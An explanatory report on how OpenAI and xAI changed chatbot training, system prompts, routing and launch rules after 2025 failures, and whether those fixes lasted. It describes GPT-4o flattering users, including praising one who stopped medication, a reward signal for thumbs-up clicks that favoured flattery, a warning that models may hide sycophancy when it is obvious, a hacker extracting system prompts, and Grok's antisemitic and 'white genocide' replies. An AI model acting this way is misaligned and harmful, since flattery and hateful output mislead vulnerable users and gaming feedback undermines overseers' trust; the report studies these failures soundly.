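# AI developers' safety changes after the public failures of 2025, and whether they lasted

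## How a chatbot's behaviour is set, and what it means for a safety promise to last

In 2025 four public failures led three AI companies to change how they build, test or restrict their chatbots. In April OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flatter its users. In May Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, denied the Holocaust, and in July it called itself "MechaHitler" (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). In August Reuters revealed internal Meta rules that allowed chatbots to talk romantically with children. That same month, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his death.

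Meta confirmed that its rules were genuine and, according to Global News, removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. The Raine family alleged that ChatGPT had given their son advice on suicide (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025). OpenAI replied in a court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

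The measures that followed were reactive fixes, meaning changes a company makes to a product, process or policy in response to a public failure. A chatbot's behaviour comes from several layers, and how long a fix lasts depends partly on which layer the company changes. A developer can alter some layers within hours and others only through a new round of training.

### The layers of control

The deepest of these layers is post-training, which uses examples and rewards to shape the model's behaviour after the base model is built. OpenAI described its procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff first train the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system rates them and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated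 ones less likely.

Each score that feeds into this rating is called a reward signal. OpenAI used signals for whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The balance between signals also affects a model's behaviour. The April changes included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

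Change at this layer is slow. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Going back is quicker if the company still has the old version, and the full return to the earlier GPT-4o took around 24 hours. Removing the cause of a fault can take much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often. Staff traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written text as training examples. The company dropped the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI resorted to a written instruction not to mention the creatures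 in Codex, its programming tool.

Outsiders see very little of post-training. They can test the finished model, and for a big launch they can read the system card, in which the developer reports the model's safety tests. Smaller updates come with less documentation. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described GPT-4o as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes" but did not mention a new reward signal.

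The goblin instruction was in a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's messages to steer a chatbot. A developer can change a system prompt quickly because this only requires editing text. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce its flattery, but did not begin withdrawing the model until Monday. In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing only the prompt. A company can undo such an edit just as quickly, even by accident. In July 2025 a code update at xAI brought discarded instructions back into use, and Grok ran on them for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

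Changing a system prompt has limits as a remedy. Musk wrote that month, in a post that Maginative reproduced, that he had spent hours on Grok's system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The software developer Simon Willison relayed a related objection from a reader, Ian Bicking, that nobody can push other companies' models into Nazism with a small change of prompt. If that is right, the prompt explains only part of Grok's behaviour, so correcting it is only a partial fix.

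Developers decide whether outsiders can read their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a November survey of eight AI companies, found that Anthropic and xAI published theirs and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. But Anthropic's disclosure covered only the Claude website and mobile apps, not the API, through which other companies' software uses the model, and it omitted the descriptions of the tools available to Claude.

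Developers also put software around the model. A filter screens messages or responses and flags or blocks some of them, while a router chooses which of several models will answer. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring showed a rise in content flags.

On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon route conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a question at length before answering. By the end of the month OpenAI was testing a safety router, and on 3 October it changed the destination to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that it had retrained for such conversations. The routing rule itself needs no training, so a company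 can change or drop it at short notice. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that the switch applied message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Users can therefore find out which model replied, but not what triggered the switch.

Product settings determine who may use which features. In its September announcement, OpenAI promised that within a month parents would be able to link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over, turn off memory and chat history, and receive a notice when the system detected acute distress. Rules for age-appropriate responses would apply by default. A company can add or remove a setting without retraining anything, and anyone with an account can see that the setting exists. It is harder to tell whether it reaches the right people, because a rule for teenagers protects only those whom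 the company recognises as teenagers. One way to address this is age prediction, software that infers from an account's use whether its holder is probably a minor. Settings can also block access to a type of product, such as AI characters, which are chatbots with an invented or celebrity personality rather than general assistants.

All of these methods are based on written rules, which are the easiest thing to change. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec in December 2025 and clarified its guidance on teenagers' relationships with the assistant in August 2026. Meta deleted passages from its chatbot standards within weeks of a reporter's questions. An amended document is good evidence of what a company wants, but the chatbot changes only when someone applies the amendment to its training, prompts, filters or settings.

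### What OpenAI checked before a release in early 2025

Before releasing a ChatGPT update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff then talked with the model in sessions the company informally called "vibe checks". If the update looked good and had passed its safety checks, OpenAI ran an A/B test, a trial that gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

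Few of these results were enough, under OpenAI's rules, to block a launch. The tests that could do so mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also examined how its models answered questions about suicide and health. It tested for deception and for hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, but used those tests more to track progress than to block launches. It had no release test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and researchers at the company were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

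A separate set of checks for catastrophic risk applied to models that might be among the most capable. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm, for example through biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control of AI systems. A developer's frontier safety framework is its written policy on testing for and limiting such risks. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and the company happened to publish a new version on 15 April 2025, ten days before the GPT-4o update reached all users.

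In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability under the framework only if the danger meets five criteria:

- plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: tests can follow the capability closely;
- severe, by the definition above;
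- net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt at once, or nothing can be done to prevent it once the event has happened.

Three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI may deploy such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development.

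Flattery could hardly have qualified, because any harm it does builds up over many conversations and the company can limit it by withdrawing the model. OpenAI had also just removed persuasion, the closest of its earlier risk categories, from the framework. The company still listed persuasion in a February progress report for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). In April, it moved persuasion to the Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Specialists disagreed about the overall revision. Fortune (2025) reported praise for its clearer categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, but also concerns from others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler.

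In the spring of 2025, OpenAI had numerical definitions and written thresholds for catastrophe, but its chatbot's personality depended on the judgement of staff, which favourable user data could outweigh. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that the chatbot had 500 million weekly users.

### Kinds of promise and tests of lasting

Companies made four kinds of promise after the failures of 2025. A one-off repair corrects a particular fault, as OpenAI did when it returned to the older GPT-4o. A standing process commits the company to act in a certain way every time, as in OpenAI's pledge to treat bad model behaviour as a reason to block a launch. A disclosure, such as xAI's publication of Grok's prompts, gives outsiders information. A restriction, such as parental controls, limits who may use what. One announcement often contains several kinds of promise. In its post of 2 May 2025, for example,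 OpenAI reported a repair, committed itself to a new process and promised to explain the known limitations of future updates.

Repairs and processes are worth separating because a repair can become irrelevant when the product changes, while a company can stop following a process without anyone outside noticing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges they had made to the US government and credited only five with reporting safety evaluations. It concluded that voluntary commitments need clear definitions and public verification to influence what companies do.

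The simplest test of whether a safety change lasted is whether it is still in force, though this can mislead. OpenAI never brought back the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether on 13 February 2026. After that, the fix mattered only if later models did not flatter users in the same way.

A harder test is whether the company applied the measure against its own commercial interests, for example by holding back a model it wanted to sell or giving up a feature that users liked. A launch rule isn't tested in this way as long as every model passes. The withdrawal of an o4-mini update in June 2025 is weak evidence by this standard, because the update was only meant to improve the length of responses. Some promises also allow exceptions when keeping them would put the company at a disadvantage. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust the requirements of its Preparedness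 Framework if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and keeps the overall risk of severe harm from rising meaningfully.

Outsiders may not be able to check whether a safety promise has lasted, because much of the evidence on chatbot safety consists of developers' own figures. A compliance rate is the share of a model's test responses that meet the developer's definition of desired behaviour. A prevalence estimate is the share of users or messages that show a given sign, such as suicidal planning. In both cases the developer usually chooses the definition and does the counting. With 500 million weekly users, an error of one user in a thousand amounts to half a million people.

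Companies also replace safety measures, and the replacement may be stronger or weaker. OpenAI made a change in October 2025 that could be either, when it began routing conversations about distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model. GPT-5 Instant answers faster, and OpenAI stated, based on its own tests, that it now handled these conversations just as well. If those tests are right, the change helped users in crisis.

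Grok's system prompt is an example of a disclosure that depends on a continuing process. xAI published the prompt after the failure of May 2025 and, according to the Future of Life Institute, committed to updating it regularly. The files are still public on the code-sharing site GitHub. But the page where xAI, now called SpaceXAI, lists its public projects gave 18 November 2025 as the date of their last update, while other projects on the list had changed as recently as 10 September 2026. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a third-party index, also showed no change for six months. xAI had released new models in the meantime, including Grok 4.6, which appears in the August 2026 entries of the news list on its *Grok Voice 3.0* page. xAI may have left its prompts unchanged for those ten months, but that is unlikely given the new models.

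xAI's prompts therefore remain public, but the company has apparently stopped updating them. The published files had already proved incomplete in July 2025, when Willison found that they lacked wording xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. He urged the company to update them automatically rather than manually. Outsiders can check the date on the files but cannot compare their contents with the prompt in use. xAI's list of projects contained no newer collection of chat prompts, and by April 2026 Willison was describing Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products.

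## April and May 2025: the flattering GPT-4o update and OpenAI's new launch rules

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company thought the change was fairly subtle and did little to publicise it beyond a release note and a post on X, in which chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". By 26 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), he had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for heavy flattery, and promised a fix.

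OpenAI staff watched usage data and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator extracted the prompt before and after the change, and Willison (2025) published the differences in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The new version replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

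Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, at first attributed the behaviour to the launch prompt. OpenAI later confirmed that the prompt's line about the user's vibe was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, explained that a prompt could not fully fix the problem. Once training has made a model sycophantic, adding or removing an instruction does not change its weights, the numerical values that determine its output.

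OpenAI started withdrawing the update on Monday 28 April. On Tuesday, Altman announced that all free users were back on an earlier version and that paying users would follow that day. OpenAI also published a short explanation on Tuesday, blaming too much focus on "short-term feedback". It published a detailed account on Friday 2 May.

The version that users returned to was also sycophantic. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and reconstructed the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Staff called the April version HH and the late-March version that replaced it GG. Altman had complained on X about "the last couple of" updates, not only the latest. OpenAI kept GG because returning to a still older model would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

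OpenAI's own posts described GG only as more balanced. GG may well have been more balanced than HH, but it means the rollback removed the worst version and left a milder form of the problem in the default chatbot. After the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it answered that no evidence supported this in a literal sense. One such question can't show how the model responded to people in long or personal conversations.

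### What users reported

In the most serious of the widely shared examples, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were on a spiritual awakening journey, and it replied, "I am so proud of you." Gerken reported in the BBC article *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that the user had described the exchange on Reddit and that OpenAI declined to comment on the case.

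Other users tested how far the praise would go. One proposed selling excrement on a stick as a novelty gift. ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and, by the user's account, advised putting $30,000 into it. Willison (2025) called this his favourite example. Another user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. CNN quoted ChatGPT's reply that the user had "prioritized what mattered most" to them in the moment.

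These cases come from screenshots and users' own accounts, so outsiders cannot see what came earlier in the conversation or whether the user had set special instructions. At least two were jokes. The cases show that the model could behave this way, but not how often it did. OpenAI, which could see far more, acknowledged on 2 May that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and over-reliance.

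### How the training went wrong

To build an update, OpenAI tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, combines the promising ones in a single model and evaluates the result. The candidates for April included better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined.

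OpenAI described the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in more detail than the other changes. It considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them.

Two changes that look harmless can together weaken the main reward signal's check on sycophancy, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a café that serves soggy cereal, and the model writes a candid answer that warns of the risk and a flattering one that praises the idea. The main reward signal gives the candid answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60. A second signal, which predicts how likely the user is to click thumbs-up, gives them 0.30 and 0.90. The training system multiplies the second score by a weight of 0.2 and adds the result to the first.

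Suppose also that OpenAI changes some of the training data, and that as a side effect the main signal's scores for the two answers move closer together, to 0.75 and 0.65. All the numbers here are made up.

| Training set-up (invented figures) | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| Thumbs signal added | 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.86 | 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.78 | Candid |
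| Training data changed | 0.75 | 0.65 | Candid |
| Both changes together | 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.81 | 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.83 | Flattering |

The candid answer wins when either change is tested alone, but with both in place the flattering answer wins by 0.02. Even a margin that small can change the model's character if it recurs across many prompts in training.

The weight on predicted clicks matters as much as the combination of changes. In the example, the flattering answer is 0.60 ahead on predicted clicks. It overtakes the candid one only if the weight is above one third with the original data, or above one sixth with the changed data. A lower weight could therefore have prevented the reversal even with the other changes in place. This makes OpenAI's explanation compatible with the blunter one that Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, in which staff found they had given too much weight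 to the exchanges users liked.

OpenAI has not published the real weights, and its two posts leave some doubt about what was new. Willison (2025) was surprised that the company, which had collected the clicks for a couple of years, had apparently never trained on them in this way before. But in its 29 April post, OpenAI had described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. It may therefore have used the clicks before, but not as a separate signal.

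Meta ran a similar experiment on its own chatbot and published the results. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would mark a response with a heart. They added this prediction as a third reward signal, alongside helpfulness, weighted at 0.7, and safety, weighted at 0.3. Three versions of the chatbot gave the hearts weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3.

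Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The most visible difference was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. Han and colleagues also warn that a model trained too hard to earn hearts can learn tricks such as closing with "Bye! Sending Love!" They did not measure sycophancy, but their results show that the same change can improve a company's A/B test figures and make its chatbot worse.

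People's preference for flattery is less certain than the April episode suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), also at Meta, examined three large collections of human judgements between chatbot responses. For each collection, they subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable response from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a set from paid workers, 8.6 in public votes on the website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in a set that covered five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right.

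The average is more reassuring than the Chatbot Arena result for unfounded moral or interpersonal claims by users, where the difference grew to 23.4 points. In the five-country set, the difference for such claims was slightly negative. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena is probably the most similar to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because ordinary users vote there on responses to their own messages. That makes OpenAI's diagnosis plausible, although nobody outside the company has been able to test it on ChatGPT's data.

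Even a weak preference for flattery can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that stronger optimisation during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy if flattering responses are over-represented among the highest-scoring responses that the model produces before this stage of training. This can happen even if people do not favour flattery in most cases.

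OpenAI was more cautious about blaming memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives more reason to suspect memory. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The researchers supplied the profiles themselves and did not test ChatGPT's 2025 memory feature.

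### Why OpenAI's review let the update through

The engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. One of them, HH, stood out in the A/B tests that followed. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The automated tests, including those of behaviour, also looked good.

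The A/B results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks and then used the same measure to judge it, so a chatbot that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and testing. The tests were also poorly suited to detecting a harm that builds up over time. OpenAI concluded that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve, and accepted that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to reveal sycophancy in enough detail.

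OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, though such tests already existed elsewhere. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, listed two public collections of sycophancy test material. OpenAI was working on its own sycophancy evaluations, but they were not ready.

The remaining check was to have people try the model by hand. OpenAI says some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. The New York Times reconstruction suggests a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the paper that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees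 recalled that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

The two accounts can both be true, because staff could discuss a problem in Slack without recording it as a finding of the formal review. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But the difference matters for judging the decision to launch. If the testers had only a vague unease, OpenAI lacked the means to interpret it, whereas if the team had named the fault, managers launched the update despite a warning that turned out to be accurate.

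OpenAI said it was choosing between good test results and the "subjective flags" of its experts. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the release, which OpenAI did not disclose in its posts.

Commercial goals were part of the background. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Turley, who ran ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the New York Times that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a poor measure of usefulness here, since people may also come back to a chatbot because it praises them. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that users who gave a larger share of thumbs-up on their first day were more likely to be active in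 their second week.

A Georgetown Law brief presents the failure as part of a longer decline in safety work at OpenAI. It lists the closure of a long-term safety team in May 2024, the later departure of nearly half of the company's researchers working on the safety of highly capable AI, and an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. The sequence suggests a link, but the brief does not show that any of these events caused the April failure. More time would not have made up for the lack of a sycophancy test in the release process, and the hands-on testers noticed the problem in the time they had.

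### The promises of 2 May

OpenAI listed six changes to its process in its 2 May post. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process (fourth row below).

| What OpenAI promised | How far outsiders can check it |
|---|---|
| To approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as launch-blocking concerns. It would block launches on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". | Hardly at all. A blocked launch leaves no public trace unless OpenAI or its staff disclose it. |
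| To add, "in some cases", an opt-in "alpha" phase in which interested users give direct feedback before launch. | Easily when it happens, because users have to join. The words "in some cases" let OpenAI skip it without breaking the promise. |
| To give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in final decisions before any user receives a model. | Hardly at all. OpenAI gave no measure of how much weight they had before. |
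| To improve its automated tests and A/B experiments quickly, and add sycophancy tests to the release process. | In part. OpenAI can publish results, and outsiders can run their own tests on the released model. The A/B tests remain private. |
| To evaluate better whether models follow the Model Spec. | In part. The Model Spec is public, so anyone can write tests based on it. |
| To announce updates to ChatGPT's models proactively, "subtle" or not, and explain their known limitations. | Better than the rest, because release notes are public and carry dates. |

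The launch-blocking rule is the most important of these because it would reverse the choice OpenAI made in April. Expert testers' unease could be enough to stop a model that users liked. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who would decide, so it could judge every future objection too weak and still claim to follow the rule. A launch held back because testers objected, despite favourable user data, would be convincing evidence that OpenAI follows the rule, but the public would learn of it only if someone disclosed it.

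The promise to announce updates is easier to verify, though not completely. Outsiders can see whether a release note lists limitations, but not whether OpenAI knew of others, and they may miss an unannounced update unless the chatbot's behaviour changes visibly. OpenAI may also struggle to describe its own changes. In an August 2024 release note, it wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how a new version's responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. It is unclear whether "felt slightly off" would have counted as a known limitation if the new rule had applied in April.

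None of the six changes concerns the training method that produced the fault. In its first post, on 29 April, OpenAI did promise to refine its core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily. It did not commit in either post to stop using thumbs-up clicks as a reward.

### The critics' objections and OpenAI's answers

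Willison had called the first post "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which he compared to a good engineering report after a service outage. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its hands-on testers, and its most significant promise was better release notes.

Others doubted that new launch rules would address the cause of the flattery. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, pointed out before the rollback that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from those in OpenAI's Model Spec. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) also quoted his warning that training a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". If he is right, a model could pass a simple test for exaggerated praise and still adapt its advice to what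 the user hopes to hear. OpenAI's promise of broader tests partly answers this objection, but the company did not explain how it would detect flattery that testers and users fail to notice.

A week after the rollback, Adler argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that OpenAI should certainly have had sycophancy tests, but that their absence was only part of the problem. He asked what such tests would have shown and whether ChatGPT was really fixed. Both questions were fair when the default model was GG. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford University, told Goldman that a full solution would probably need substantial changes to how developers train models. He and other researchers regarded sycophancy as an industry-wide problem.

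OpenAI partly agreed. It conceded that its tests would not catch everything and argued that public use helps reveal subtle faults in tone and style. That is realistic, but it means some users encounter a fault before the company finds it. On a service as large as ChatGPT, even a fault that lasts four days can reach a great many people.

OpenAI's other response was to give users more choice. TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with* reported on a Reddit question session with Joanne Jang, the company's head of model behaviour. She described work on a default personality that might be acceptable to everyone, which she admitted was "not feasible", and on preset personalities for users to choose from. Presets would help people who find the praise annoying, but would do little for those who like it and are most at risk from it, since they have no reason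 to switch to a more critical chatbot.

Georgetown Law objected that by 30 July, nearly three months after the promises, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. In its brief, Georgetown Law also asked how OpenAI had told people who used the April version that their conversations might have reinforced harmful emotions or encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's two posts explain the fault to the public, but neither mentions notifying those users.

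## February to December 2025: offensive Grok posts and the publication of its system prompts

OpenAI traced its April failure to training, whereas xAI blamed the system prompt, or code that changed it, for three Grok scandals in 2025. In May, xAI promised to publish the prompts so that anyone could check them. That promise was first tested within eight weeks.

People can use Grok as a private assistant on grok.com and in apps, or tag its public account in a post on X, Musk's social network. xAI writes separate prompts for the assistant and the X account.

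### The February edit

Shortly after xAI released Grok 3 in February, X users asked the model who spread the most misinformation. Its displayed reasoning included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", which appeared to be part of Grok's search instructions, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

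Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the edit. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had changed the prompt without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out. Nolan described the censorship as brief, but the posts she quoted do not show when it began.

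xAI promised nothing new at this stage. Babuschkin thought "the system is working as it should", because the company deliberately let users see its prompts. Users had indeed caught the edit. But they had to get the text out of the chatbot themselves, and they had no dated record of earlier versions to compare it with.

### The edit of 14 May and the three measures

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone at xAI changed the prompt for Grok's X account so that it gave a set response on a political topic. Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported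 that this lasted "a few hours".

xAI did not comment until the following evening. It then blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had violated its policies and values. It named nobody, and it acknowledged that whoever made the change had got around its existing review process. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that xAI did not explain how one person could do this without anyone noticing at first.

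On 15 May, Grok also wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI did not clarify whether the previous day's edit was responsible, and described a side effect as possible. Grok's ordinary instructions may also have contributed. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that the first prompts xAI published described Grok as "extremely skeptical".

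xAI announced three measures, which NBC News' *Musk's xAI says Grok's 'white genocide' posts resulted from an unauthorized change* (2025) set out.

xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could "give feedback to every prompt change", according to IT-Online. GitHub keeps dated versions of each file, and readers can compare any two line by line. They can also report a problem by opening an issue, or propose new wording in a pull request.

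xAI also promised "additional checks and measures" so that no employee could change a prompt without review. It did not describe them. Since the company already had a review process in May, the value of this promise depends on how the new checks differ from the old ones.

Finally, xAI said a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock and handle incidents that automated systems missed, so that the company could respond faster if all other measures failed.

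Outsiders can check only the first measure directly. Anthropic had begun publishing its system prompts earlier, without a comparable scandal. According to the Future of Life Institute, it released the prompt for Claude 3 once in March 2024, had published its prompts regularly since that August, and had committed to logging changes.

### What readers can learn from a published prompt

A published prompt shows what the developer tells the chatbot to do and, if the history is complete, when each instruction was added or removed. This makes some manipulation harder to hide, since anyone who read the file would notice an order to ignore sources critical of Musk. Readers can disagree about whether subtler instructions are manipulative. For example, heise online found mostly technical directions in xAI's files and no sign of influence on content, although the same release included the line about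 extreme scepticism.

The published prompt file does not show how Grok was trained. In April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other hidden control. When someone asked for openness about such methods, Babuschkin replied "Good point". In June, Musk invited X users to post "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements for training Grok. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found many falsehoods among the replies, including a claim that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. A system prompt would not show which of the replies, if any, xAI used.

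Someone reading the prompt also can't see filters or most of the material that Grok looks up. The files on GitHub are templates that xAI's software fills in for each conversation. When Grok answers on X, it also reads the posts in the thread and may search for more, so the same instructions can lead to a harmless reply in one thread and an offensive one in another.

Readers also have to trust that the public file matches the prompt in use. In 2025 xAI copied its prompts there by hand, so the file would be wrong if someone forgot to update it.

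### July as the first test

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the following days, the company edited the public prompt, telling Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

On 8 July, Grok posted many antisemitic replies on X. It linked Jewish surnames to "extreme leftist activism". When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with "this problem", it named Hitler. Czopek quotes another reply that recommended camps. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), fourteen senators and two members of the House wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

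xAI published its explanation late on Friday 11 July. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated code "upstream" of the X account, meaning code that runs before the model receives its instructions. The update added a set of old, discarded instructions to the prompt. They were live for 16 hours, which would put the end at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI then froze the account, although, as KEYT reported, people could still talk to Grok privately.

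To find the cause, staff ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see which part produced the fault. xAI blamed three passages, which Engadget reproduced: a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"; an instruction to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response; and an instruction to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

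According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engagement and matching the tone of the thread over its other rules, so when earlier posts were hateful, its replies were too. If that is right, the prompt explains why Grok imitated the thread, while the hateful content came partly from the earlier posts.

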